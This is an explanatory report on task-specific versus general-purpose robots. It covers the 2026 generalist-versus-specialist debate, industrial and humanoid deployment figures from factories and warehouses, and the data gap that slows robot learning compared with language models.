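# Task-specific and general-purpose robots: which are deployed first, and what that means for the automation of physical work

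## What is the difference between a task-specific and a general-purpose robot?

A robot is a machine that moves objects, tools or itself under the control of a computer program. Factories have used robots since the 1960s, mostly for one job each, such as welding the same seams on one car body after another. A task-specific robot has hardware, control software or surroundings set up for one task or a few closely related ones. A general-purpose robot is meant to take on many different tasks without being re-engineered for each. A factory that relies on task-specific robots has to automate its jobs one by one, whereas a general-purpose robot could, if it worked, go from job to job much as a worker does.

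A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape, but a buyer cannot tell from its shape how many tasks it can do. Public discussion often confuses a robot's shape with its range of tasks. For example, AIhub (2026) asked a group of AI researchers in November whether humanoids are the future of robotics. The question could have been about human-like bodies or a human-like range of skills, and the answers may differ.

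### How a scripted arm works

In 1961 General Motors installed the first industrial robot, the Unimate, at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot metal parts out of a die-casting machine. It repeated a stored sequence of positions, and many factory arms still work this way.

To program such an arm, a technician uses a handheld control to move it to each position the job needs, such as the start and end of a weld, and the controller records the angle of every joint there. When the line runs, the controller computes a path through these positions and the motors follow it, often to within a fraction of a millimetre. In the simplest version, the arm has no information about the part in front of it and goes through the same motions even if the part is missing. Clamps and locating pins, known as fixtures, therefore hold each part in exactly the same place.

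The arm, its fixtures and its sensors stand in a workcell, the enclosed or marked area arranged around a robot and its task. If someone opens the gate of a fenced workcell, a switch has to stop the arm. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such control systems working when needed.

Before a robot arm can do a particular job at a particular site, engineers must choose or build a gripper, design the fixtures, teach the arm the positions it must move to, connect it to the conveyors and machines around it, and test the whole system. This work is called integration. The arm itself can be versatile, and a manufacturer may sell the same model to one plant for welding and to another for stacking boxes. Integration sets it up for one task, and when the product changes, engineers may have to redo much of this work.

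### How a learned policy works

A policy is a learned program that turns what a robot senses into movements. Its inputs are usually camera images, the current positions of the joints and an instruction in words, such as "put the parcel in the bin". It outputs numbers that specify where the joints and the gripper should go over the next moment. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. Because the policy computes each movement from the pictures, nobody has to record the parcel's position in advance, and the parcel can lie anywhere within the range that the training covered.

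A common way to train a policy is imitation. A person performs the task many times through teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, while a computer records the images and the movements the person chose. Training then adjusts the policy until its predicted movements match the recorded ones. Teleoperation can also do the work itself. 王 (2026), in *IROS观察*, reported from the exhibition floor of IROS 2026, a large robotics conference in Pittsburgh, that one exhibitor's robot mixed drinks while an employee in a virtual-reality headset and sensor gloves steered it through each step. Visitors could judge the robot's hands from this demonstration, but not whether it could mix drinks without a person controlling it.

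Large models are too slow to move a robot's joints directly. According to 雷峰网's *这届 IROS 2026 上，具身学术与产业边界正在消融* (2026), a Chinese survey of the conference's research, a large model can take several hundred milliseconds to respond, while joint control needs about a thousand updates a second. Engineers increasingly use a large model to interpret the scene and plan, and a small, fast controller to carry out the movement. LITHE, one of the systems at the conference, lets the planning layer replace the fast controller's control rule in under 100 microseconds on a computer that costs about $250, without stopping the robot.

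How much a policy can do depends heavily on its training data. A robot foundation model is a policy trained on broad data from many tasks and then adapted to particular ones. Developers usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on data from one task or site. A specialist policy performs one task, and its developers may have trained it from scratch or adapted it from a foundation model.

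Terminology varies between companies. Plus One Robotics' *Generalist vs Specialist* compares models on a single warehouse job, picking up parcels and placing them in bins at speed. The company uses "specialist" for models trained from scratch on that exact task and setup, and "generalist" for large pretrained models that should need little fine-tuning. Even this one job differs between sites, because the lighting changes, parcels reflect glare and installers mount cameras at different angles. A parcel robot therefore needs some transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, to do the same job in another building.

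### Broad bodies and broad software

A robot's hardware and control software can each be narrow or broad, which gives four combinations. The welding cell is narrow in both, because its arm has a welding torch and fixtures around it, and its controller runs a script.

A broad model can also run a fixed pair of arms. QOSHE's *Generalist Is Betting Its Robot-Training Gloves Will Usher In Robotics’ ChatGPT Moment* (April 2026) describes two arms with pincers whose only job was to open plastic bags on a conveyor belt and put plush toys inside. When a toy snagged halfway, the free arm took hold of the bag's other side, and the robot shook the toy down and put the bag back on the belt, a recovery nobody had programmed. The robot's developer, Generalist, trains a foundation model called GEN-1. The company's *Beyond World Models* (2026) explains that about 99% of the model's parameters were trained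 from scratch, instead of adding robot movements to an existing model of images and text. The company also reports that GEN-1 needs one hour of robot data for each of its headline task results, a figure that the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* picked out for scrutiny. While it bags toys, such a robot is as task-specific as the welding cell, and its owner would notice the model's breadth when the arms had to start a different job.

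A humanoid robot can also be task-specific if its software handles only one task. 雷峰网 describes VOFA, a research system that makes a humanoid push heavy objects. Its software plans a path from camera images and adjusts the contact force and whole-body posture. The robot pushed loads of 17 kilograms and succeeded in more than 80% of real-world trials. A body of that shape might also be able to carry objects, climb or reach into shelves, but VOFA's software is designed for pushing.

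Figure, a Californian start-up, is trying to make both the body and the software of its robots general-purpose. In September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoids do household tasks there without new training, using a model called Helix 2.5. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, presents the system as a way to transfer learned skills to unfamiliar homes and objects. Thirty unfamiliar homes are a harder test than a laboratory kitchen, and Adcock released four hours of video. However, the posts don't include a success rate or the number of interventions, the occasions on which a person must help, reset or take over from a robot. They are also evidence only about new places, so it remains an open question whether the same robot can take on new kinds of task.

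### The 2026 debate over generalists and specialists

Roboticists debated these choices at IROS 2026 in a plenary panel on 30 September, "Should robots be generalists or specialists?" (Smith, 2026, *What's coming up at #IROS2026?*). The moderators, Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University, defined generalists as robots that can do everything humans can do, and specialists as robots that perform specific tasks reliably and rapidly (Mason, 2026, *Should robots be generalists or specialists?*). By these definitions, specialists already work in factories and warehouses, but no generalist exists yet.

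The moderators' test is very strict. A robot that could do two hundred different jobs in kitchens and warehouses would fail it, even though that robot would be general-purpose by any ordinary standard.

Matthew Mason, who argued for specialist robots alongside Nancy Amato, Toshi Fukuda and Yu Sun, described robots in a way that allows for cases between the two types. He pictured a space of every task anyone might ask a robot to do, in which each robot covers a region called its scope. A welding robot and an order-picking robot each cover a different small region, and a human-equivalent robot covers a very large one. Animals also have regions. The octopus's overlaps with the human one, though neither contains the other, and the ant's lies entirely outside the human one.

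Mason argued that wanting only generalist robots means wanting to erase every small region and keep the one large one. Nobody would want only generalists in nature, where species fit different niches, or in a kitchen, where a person is the generalist and the dishwasher, blender and rice cooker are specialists. Mason concluded that some robots should be generalists and that the right mix depends on the application. Mason also compared the history of robotics with that of astronomy. Just as Copernicus moved humans away from the centre of the universe, roboticists from the 1960s on moved away from the human-shaped robots of science fiction, and a return to building only humanoids would put humans back at the centre.

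The kitchen example is stronger than the one from nature. Evolution does not shop for species, whereas a factory manager compares prices, and a general machine built in the millions might undercut a special one built in the hundreds. The comparison with Copernicus concerns shape more than scope, since a broadly capable robot could have wheels and four arms. The picture also leaves out how well a robot does each task. One can add that with a threshold. If *T* is the set of all tasks and *p* the success rate that a buyer requires, a robot's scope becomes

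S(p) = { t in T : probability of success at t ≥ p }.

As the required success rate *p* rises, a robot's scope shrinks or stays the same. A robot with a very large scope at 80% may have almost none at 99.9%, while the welding cell's small scope hardly changes. Which of two robots has the wider scope can therefore depend on the failure rate the buyer will accept.

Georgia Chalvatzaki, Katerina Fragkiadaki, Philipp Wu and Huazhe Xu argued for generalists in the debate. Mason's recap covers only Mason's own three minutes, and the video was not yet available on 13 October. But other researchers have made a case for generalists in writing, based mainly on how robots learn.

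Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that the "bitter lesson" now applies to robot learning. The lesson, from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, is that general methods which exploit more computing power keep outperforming methods built on human expertise. By Vedder's account, the architecture of language models has changed little since 2019, and progress has come from data, training objectives and scale. Vedder expects robots to improve in the same way, through large-scale training on demonstrations followed by trial and error in simulation. If that is right, carefully engineered one-task programs will be replaced, as hand-written grammar rules were in machine translation. The main difficulty for this argument is that nobody has a stock of recorded robot movements comparable to the text on the web. Scaling worked for text, in Vedder's history, because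 almost every new web page added something new to the training data.

General-purpose robots have also shown behaviour that a script cannot produce. A panel at the Stanford Robotics Center discussed robots that handled unfamiliar objects or recovered from errors mid-task, and took these early examples as a sign that diverse training may give more flexible behaviour than task-specific programming alone. The toy-bagging arms are another example. According to The Robot Report, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued at a 2025 debate at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) that robots need large-scale machine learning to function reliably in the real world. However, in MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Tedrake expects that solving robotics "may take decades" and will probably need both data and explicit models.

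Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, points out that words under-specify a physical task. "Put away the groceries" leaves open where the milk goes and which way the labels face. A single demonstration on the same hardware would specify both, and Paxton sees recent results as progress towards robots that can work from one. Such a robot would need far less integration for each new job, which would remove one of the practical reasons for building task-specific robots.

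The two cases conflict less than the debate's title suggests, because Mason was talking about the scope of finished machines, while these writers are mostly talking about how the software inside them is trained. Chef Robotics' *The Case for Verticalized Embodiments in Physical AI* (2026) accepts both cases and predicts that robots will increasingly share their intelligence while their bodies stay highly specialised. This prediction suits the company's business, which is selling robots for food production, but it is coherent, and the toy-bagging arms already fit it.

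### Three claims about what comes first

The debate was about what robots should be. Many researchers and analysts also make a forecast, that robots will lag behind software AI and will enter workplaces one task at a time. It combines three claims:

- Robotics trails software AI.
- Narrow deployments precede broad ones.
- This ordering slows or reshapes the automation of physical work.

Goldberg's abstract for a June 2026 talk, in ICRA's *Plenary Sessions* (2026), supports the claim of a lag. Goldberg writes that internet-scale datasets have let language and vision models generalise across tasks, while robot manipulation, the handling of objects, "remains fundamentally data-limited". In the talk's title, Goldberg asks whether agentic coding, in which AI agents write and test programs, can close the gap. If it can, progress in software AI would shorten the lag.

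Whether robotics lags behind AI software is a separate question from whether narrow robots come first. Robotics could trail for years and then produce general-purpose robots from the start, with one model running many machines in many jobs soon after its release. Narrow robots can also come first without a lag. The Unimate, a very narrow robot, was already doing useful work in 1961, when AI software had barely left the laboratory.

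Most of the evidence so far that task-specific robots come first is that many deployed robots are still specialists. The Stanford panel attributed this to designers building them around narrow tasks and controlled environments. Zhu (2023), in *Pathway to Generalist Robots*, proposed a longer sequence in which specialist robots are followed by generalist models, which developers then specialise for particular work. Zhu compares this to the history of engines, from Savery's steam pump of 1698 through Watt's engine to the steam turbine and the internal combustion engine. On this view, a workplace full of one-task robots could be at either end of the sequence. Someone watching two robot arms bag toys could not tell from the job alone whether the arms were early specialists or ran on a general model specialised for bagging.

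The claim about automation also depends on each narrow robot remaining slow and expensive to set up. If that holds, machines spread job by job, and so does the displacement effect, which is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that workers did. But if one hour of robot data and a light refit were enough to start a new job, narrow robots could spread through a thousand tasks almost as fast as a single general-purpose robot could. The delay to automation might then be small, even though robotics had trailed software AI and narrow robots had come first.

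## Which robots do paid work in factories and warehouses today?

Most robots doing paid work today are factory arms, each set up for one job. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years before. The federation, an industry association, published the count in September 2026 with its annual World Robotics report. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots during 2025, including 354,000 (59%) in China. The United States followed with almost 38,500, Japan with about 36,200, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with fewer than 25,000.

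Three industries bought 72% of China's new robots. Makers of electrical and electronic goods installed 96,400, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Electronics and car plants make the same product in long runs, which suits a machine that repeats one routine.

The federation counts machines, not tasks, so its total doesn't show how narrow the machines are. A 2026 assessment of autonomous robots by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a better idea. It covered robots that sense their surroundings and act without human control, and left out "the large majority of deployed industrial robots" because those follow scripted or teleoperated routines. One of its examples is an arm in a pharmaceutical plant that moves vials between fixed positions.

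Warehouses rely more on machines that carry things. Amazon has over a million robotic units in its facilities, and Epoch AI notes that most have limited autonomy. Most are wheeled carriers that bring shelves or carts to a worker or another machine, so they fall outside the federation's count of industrial robots. *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景* (张, January 2026) covers six main uses for humanoids identified by the market research company IDC. Humanoids were gaining ground in all but warehouse logistics, where purpose-built carriers still dominated.

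Such carriers can do a large share of a company's work without being versatile. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre, outside Toronto, with robots. The centre handles nearly half of the retailer's national online orders.

### How Vulcan and Stretch work

Picking is harder to automate than carrying because the robot must handle many different objects. Amazon's Vulcan is a stationary arm that picks items from storage pods, which are shelving units with many small compartments, and also stows items in them. It has to adjust its grip to each item, since a grip that holds a book or a bottle could crush a bag of sweets. It works at close to human speed on each operation, according to Epoch AI, and handles more items than a person over a long period because it takes no breaks.

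Amazon set up much of the work to suit its Vulcan robot arm. Vulcan operates in a zone without people, its hardware allows only small horizontal and vertical movements, and a person takes over when it can't handle an item. These limits allow Vulcan to handle a very wide range of goods.

Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers and puts them on a conveyor belt. The clothing retailer Gap uses it in its warehouses, and it appears to work faster than people do. Every item is a box, though the weights vary, and the container walls limit where the boxes can be. Stretch is autonomous only while it unloads, and an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

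Epoch AI estimates that robots like Stretch and Vulcan are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists rather than operators' logs. It also says that the two robots work "among humans", which seems to conflict with its own description of Vulcan's zone. Stretch is fully on the market, but Vulcan was still officially in beta a year before the assessment.

### Five industrial tasks, from research to production

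Epoch AI sorted tasks into five stages:

- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task at real sites, within a limited area or scope.
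- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the safety and quality standards of the field.

It looked for the best robot for each task, whatever the robot's shape. The table lists its conclusions for the five industrial tasks.

| Task | Stage | Best results that Epoch AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying fragility and weight | Production deployment | Vulcan and Stretch at work in warehouses |
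| Sort and handle parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | A Figure humanoid, about 95% accurate over an uncut hour, at roughly a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Four types of rigid connector in open ports, with no failures, at 27 seconds each |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Keys, earphones and shoelaces, mostly three to five times slower than a person |
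| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot that positions one type of plank while a person drives the screws |

Some of the low placings depend on how Epoch AI defined the task. For small objects, the robot has to handle keys and locks that were not in its training data, and for furniture, it has to build a model it has never trained on. A robot that reliably opened one particular lock would therefore fail the test. A robot from the start-up Physical Intelligence unlocked a door and a lockbox, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those very locks. The company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time across the set of household challenges that included the key.

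Epoch AI found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer. Most demonstrations involve a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting. Epoch AI advises that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed." It accepts that some factories and warehouses can manage without transfer, because their owners can design the surroundings around the robot. A building site changes every day, so a robot there needs transfer.

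Epoch AI is less concerned about speed. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot that works 20 hours a day can make up for some of that. Twenty hours is two and a half eight-hour shifts, so a robot can be up to two and a half times slower than a worker and still match their daily output. Figure's parcel robot, at a quarter of a worker's speed, would manage a little over 60% of that output.

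News from later in 2026 mostly supports these placings. Picking is still the clearest case of production use. Epoch AI knew of no real deployment for parcel sorting, but The Robot Report has since listed sortation among the jobs that the humanoid Digit does for customers. If those jobs resemble Epoch AI's parcel task, parcel sorting has reached the pilot stage, but the listing gives no volumes or error rates. A related job in car plants is still at the laboratory stage. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) describes a trial in which wheeled humanoids are to take components from bins and arrange them in the order that assembly stations need. Audi's logistics staff and machines make about a million such picks a day. The October announcement gave no speed or error rate for the robots.

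Epoch AI's placing of cable insertion in the laboratory is the one most likely to mislead, because a factory already uses robots for the task. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, which robots usually handle badly. Epoch AI knew of this deployment but placed the task in the laboratory because its own test takes place inside a cramped PC case. On CATL's line, the robot repeatedly meets the same kind of pack with the socket in reach, so a factory can already use a narrow version of a skill that is years from general use. The evidence is thin, though. The 99% is CATL's own figure, and Epoch AI's account doesn't give the number of robots or interventions. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, adds that the robot maker Galbot announced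 a successful test on CATL's lines in March, without naming the task.

Epoch AI's other two placings, for small-object insertion and furniture assembly, look right. The closest factory case to small-object insertion is a line in Hangzhou where humanoids load wheel-hub bearings into machines. The bearings have inner diameters of 80 to 120 millimetres and go to preset positions, so loading them is much easier than fitting a key into an unfamiliar lock. Humanoids in factories mostly load, carry and plug in parts, which gives no reason to change the placing of furniture assembly.

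### Where new humanoids go

Humanoid sales are growing fast from a small base. IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 432% more than a year earlier, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Chinese buyers took about 78% of these robots. Using the same data, Koetsier (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* that Shanghai-based AgiBot sold over 8,600 and its rival Unitree about 5,000.

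Most of these robots don't do the work that their makers advertise. IDC found that 69% went to research and education, performances and displays, and government centres that collect training data. The share was 83.8% in 2025. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) describes the other 30% or so as going into real-world work, but that includes shops and tourist sites as well as factories, so the industrial share is smaller.

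Counterpoint Research, which uses finer categories, counted just over 22,000 humanoid shipments in the same six months. Manufacturing received 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 humanoids together. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as in unstaffed pharmacies. At the 2025 rate, factories install roughly 300,000 industrial robots in six months, about 75 for every humanoid that went to a factory or warehouse.

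Other counts disagree, including on how the robots are used. TechNode (2026) reported a total of about 19,100 and put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. Much of the gap may come from how surveys define "commercial". AgiBot's small X2 is popular in China's rental market for performances, and a robot hired to dance at a shop opening could count as commercial in one survey and as entertainment in another. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, reported an industry committee's far higher total of more than 40,000 from China alone.

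Trackers disagree even about single companies, with estimates for Unitree ranging from about 5,000 to more than 7,000 humanoids. IDC and Counterpoint Research agree that well over half of new humanoids go to research, data collection and shows, and their breakdowns are more detailed than TechNode's. Their figures for how humanoids are used are more reliable than anyone's exact total.

### Digit at GXO and Schaeffler

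Digit, made by Agility Robotics of Oregon, has one of the best-documented work records of any humanoid. It can carry about 16 kilograms. O'Brien (2026), in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, describes its legs as bending like a bird's and its hands as closer to grippers or claws than to human hands.

The logistics company GXO uses Digit at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Mobile robots bring plastic totes to Digit, which lifts each one off and puts it on a conveyor. Agility's fleet software, Arc, coordinates the handover at both ends. GXO began with a pilot in late 2023 and signed a commercial agreement in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). GXO reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there. Because this figure comes from the customer, it is stronger evidence than most in this field.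 It averages fewer than 300 totes per working day from June 2024 to the end of 2025, and Sellers calls the total a small volume for a large distribution centre.

At the German parts maker Schaeffler, Digit carries bins of newly made parts. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its stock market listing, Agility said Digit had moved about 25,000 totes at Schaeffler's sites with roughly 98% operational accuracy, which means about 500 totes went wrong in some way. The percentage doesn't separate dropped totes from second attempts at a grip, which are very different failures for a factory, and it doesn't show how often a person had to help. The count is Agility's own, but it deserves more trust than a press release because a company that misleads investors in such a filing risks legal penalties.

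The number of Digits at work is harder to establish. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* estimates about 75, with a range of 40 to 150. It lists only two sites as publicly verified operations with heavy use: Flowery Branch and Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina. At Cheraw, Digit has worked eight-hour daily shifts since early 2025. The tracker's estimate is an outside guess, but two of Agility's own figures allow a rough check.

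*Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) cites a filing in which Agility reported that its Digit robots had logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. A robot working one eight-hour shift a day logs about 2,000 hours a year, so this is about 32 robot-years. Agility says Digit has been in commercial use for nearly three years, which implies an average of 11 or 12 robots working full shifts. The company's 2025 revenue was $1.8 million, about what 18 robots would bring in a year at the rental price planned for the next model. The number at work now may be higher, because the fleet may have grown and some robots may run for only part of the day, but it is probably still in the tens.

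Agility has orders for many more robots than it has in its fleet. The company reports more than $300 million in orders for its next model, all from one customer. GeekWire found in the fine print of an earlier announcement that the orders came from a three-year contract with an unnamed buyer for 1,000 robots and depended on milestones.

Today's Digits also seem to need some separation from people. In June 2026 Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that upcoming versions would be able to work alongside people in warehouses and factories.

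### Humanoids in car and parts factories

BMW used Figure 02, one of Figure's earlier humanoids, for 11 months at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars, or about three parts per car. They averaged about 400 parts per working day. Figure then retired the model. These totals show that the robots could keep working for months, but not how efficiently they worked, because Sellers doesn't give the number of robots, their cycle time or a record of interventions.

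A Figure robot at BMW's Spartanburg plant has been moving components from containers into trolleys, a different task from loading sheet metal. According to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, BMW's logistics vice-president Ulrich Wieland said in August 2026 that the robots were "still slower than humans", though development was moving quickly. BMW has an interest in the trial's success, so it had little reason to say they were slower if that weren't true.

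In Leipzig, BMW is testing AEON, a humanoid from Hexagon Robotics that has wheels instead of legs. Hexagon's president, Arnaud Robert, told Koetsier (2026, *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*) that one of its jobs is to pick up a car's spoiler and carry it about 100 feet (30 metres) from one production line to another. A fixed arm could not move the spoiler that far, and an ordinary carrier could not pick it up. Robert said that AEON also does other kinds of handling at BMW and can inspect parts and scan spaces. These are the maker's claims, and BMW describes humanoids more cautiously, as a supplement to its existing automation.

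Hexagon also has a plan with Schaeffler that could eventually reach 1,000 robots. Robert wants them to work as a fleet that moves between jobs as demand shifts, and argues that a humanoid has to be multipurpose to be worth using. The company mainly tracks cycle time and human intervention. Figures for both from the same robots doing several jobs would be good evidence for a general-purpose machine.

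The fullest recent numbers come from the bearing line in Hangzhou. Leju Robotics and the car-parts supplier Zhaofeng have 15 humanoids there, which take bearings out of wire-mesh bins and place them in machine tools. Le Fil Robotique gives the two companies' figures, which no outsider has audited:

- The robots cover 15 workstations and more than ten part types.
- They succeed about 98% of the time, though the companies don't define a success or say whether it includes human help.
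- One loading cycle takes 35 to 40 seconds, against about 15 for a skilled worker.
- In just over two months, the line produced more than 60,000 parts.

The robots also seem to have been idle much of the time. At 40 seconds a cycle, loading 60,000 parts takes about 670 hours, or about 45 minutes a day for each of 15 robots over 60 days. The average would be higher if some of the robots started late, but the 15 robots clearly did not match the output of 15 workers.

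Several other manufacturers are at an earlier stage or have released less detail. Mercedes is testing humanoids from Apptronik for sorting and handling components. Hyundai plans to use robots from Boston Dynamics, which it owns, to organise parts for assembly workers. AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at the electronics maker Longcheer and the car-parts maker Joyson, according to Counterpoint Research. General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, says hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are".

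Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California, in the last quarter of 2026. It had stopped making two car models there to free up part of the factory. On an earnings call on 21 October, Elon Musk told investors to expect slow and "somewhat bumpy" growth. Sellers reports that sales to other companies should start around the end of 2027, first for industrial, dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work. Optimus has no documented job yet, and no one can compare it with Digit until Tesla publishes what the robots do, for how many hours and with how much help.

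### General hardware, narrow jobs

The documented work of humanoid robots is much narrower than the versatility their makers advertise. AgiBot promotes one body for many uses, with parts and software that customers can change, and Hexagon wants AEON to go wherever a factory has a bottleneck. According to Sellers's summary, each deployment of Digit and Figure 02 covers one task in one controlled area. Digit has the widest range of reported tasks, with The Robot Report mentioning both machine tending and sortation, but these are spread across several customers and don't show that a single robot changes jobs during a shift.

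Zhaofeng uses humanoids for a single job, moving and loading parts between automated steps, because its fixed arms are poorly suited to some orders. Some of its export orders for spare parts cover only 250 to 300 sets, so the line often switches between part types. Adding the humanoids left the rest of the line unchanged. The fixed arms need only 10 to 15 seconds for some operations. Zhaofeng's chairman wants the humanoids close to 15 seconds a cycle before wider use, and expects that within six months to a year.

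So Zhaofeng mostly needs robots that can handle many different parts within one task, much as Vulcan handles many goods with a few movements. Leju says it has split the loading skill into more than 30 reusable modules that engineers can combine without low-level programming, cutting development from months to weeks. If the modules also work for other jobs, the same robots could take on a second task with fairly little extra development. So far the two companies have reported results only for loading.

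## Why has robotics advanced more slowly than software AI?

Many new robots run on neural networks related to the ones behind chatbots, but chatbots have improved much faster. One reason is that people had already written the text that chatbots learn from, whereas someone has to produce almost every hour of robot data. Contact between objects is also hard to simulate, robot hands are weak and have little sense of touch, and every experiment on a real machine takes time.

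*Embodied intelligence in 2026* recounts that Hans Moravec described this difference in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily do well at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was very hard. Roboticists call this observation Moravec's paradox. Goldberg gives a newer example in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025): AI systems beat people at Go, yet picking up a glass is still extremely difficult for a robot.

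Moravec's paradox describes a pattern without explaining it, and parts of the pattern have since changed. Perception and mobility were both among Moravec's hard skills. Computers became good at recognising objects in photographs after 2012, when researchers trained a neural network on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. By 2025 humanoids could do backflips but still struggled to button a shirt, as the host of the podcast Automated pointed out in the interview *Ken Goldberg* (2025). Seeing, walking and buttoning are all easy for people, so the paradox can't explain why machines have progressed faster at some than at others. The supply of training data explains more, because labelled photographs were plentiful, and simulators produce good practice data for walking but much poorer data for handling cloth.

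### The 100,000-year data gap

A language model learns by predicting the next word, so almost any text can serve as training data. Epoch AI estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text. Training data for a robot policy must pair video with motor commands, and for delicate work, fingertip forces matter too. Factories have run robots for decades but saved little of this data, and most of those robots repeated one motion.

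Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, put a number on the shortage. The calculation, which Goldberg explained on the podcast, goes as follows:

1. Measure all data in hours of human time. For text, this is the time a person would need to read it. For robot data, it is the time an operator spent controlling the robot. Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence suggested this comparison.
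2. Assume that a person reads a book in two hours.
3. Apply this to the training data of a large model of text and images. The result is about 1.2 billion hours, the equivalent of 600 million books.
4. Take the largest robot dataset reported at the time, Physical Intelligence's 10,000 hours, and count it as one year.
5. Divide 1.2 billion by 10,000. The answer is 120,000, which Goldberg rounds to 100,000.

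If robot data were collected at a rate of one year's worth per year, matching the data used to train a chatbot would take about 100,000 years. Goldberg expects a shorter wait, but uses the figure to argue that collecting data by hand at that pace will not be enough.

Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, estimates the reading time at 100 million hours, a twelfth of Goldberg's figure, assuming 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word. At that speed, 100 million hours is about 2.3 trillion tokens and 1.2 billion hours is about 28 trillion, so most of the difference comes from how large a language model each author assumed.

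The size of the data gap between robots and language models depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Scientific American quotes a calculation that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data through the eyes than the largest language models have trained on. Four years is less than 20,000 waking hours. If raw data is counted instead of hours, 10,000 hours of robot video could already exceed all the text those models trained on, and the gap would disappear. That comparison would also be misleading, because each video frame is nearly the same as the one before and adds little. Nobody has a good unit for how much a robot can learn from an hour of data.

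The rate of collection has changed most since Goldberg's estimate. By November 2025, Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of real-world handling data and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. It was collecting in a week what Goldberg had counted as a year's worth. At that pace, collecting 1.2 billion hours of data would take about 2,300 years.

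It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* shows how much further assumptions can shrink the estimate. It sets a target of 2 trillion useful tokens, about what the language model Llama 2 trained on, and counts only one useful token per camera frame at ten frames a second. One robot running nonstop would need about 6,300 years. Allowing for idle time and unhelpful data raises this to 70,000 robot-years, close to Goldberg's figure. A fleet of 1,000 robots would take 70 years. If simulation and human video each reduce the need for robot data tenfold, the fleet's time falls to 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars.

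The two tenfold reductions are the weak part of this calculation. They multiply only if robots learn different things from simulation and video, and *It Can Think* concedes that they may not. If the hard part of robotics is the contact between gripper and object, simulation and video may not help much. The robots would also need to work in many different places, which is much harder to arrange than buying 1,000 robots.

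Robots might need either more or less data than language models. Goldberg expects them to need more, telling 80,000 Hours that a sentence is a single string drawn from perhaps 20,000 common words, while a robot with many joints can move in vastly more ways. But a robot policy built on a language and vision model already has information about objects such as cups and drawers, so it may need less. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a policy built on a video-generating model. After only 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots, its performance on unfamiliar tasks improved by more than 42% in relative terms. Goldberg's ratio fairly described how little robot data existed in 2024, but it is much weaker as a forecast, because using it that way means assuming that data will be collected at a fixed rate and that robots will need as much of it as language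 models.

### What each source of robot data leaves out

Teleoperation gives the cleanest data, because the computer records exactly what the robot's motors did. It is also the slowest source, since an operator must work for an hour to produce each hour of data. The operator usually watches through cameras and feels little of what the robot touches, so the recordings rarely show how a person would use touch to do the job.

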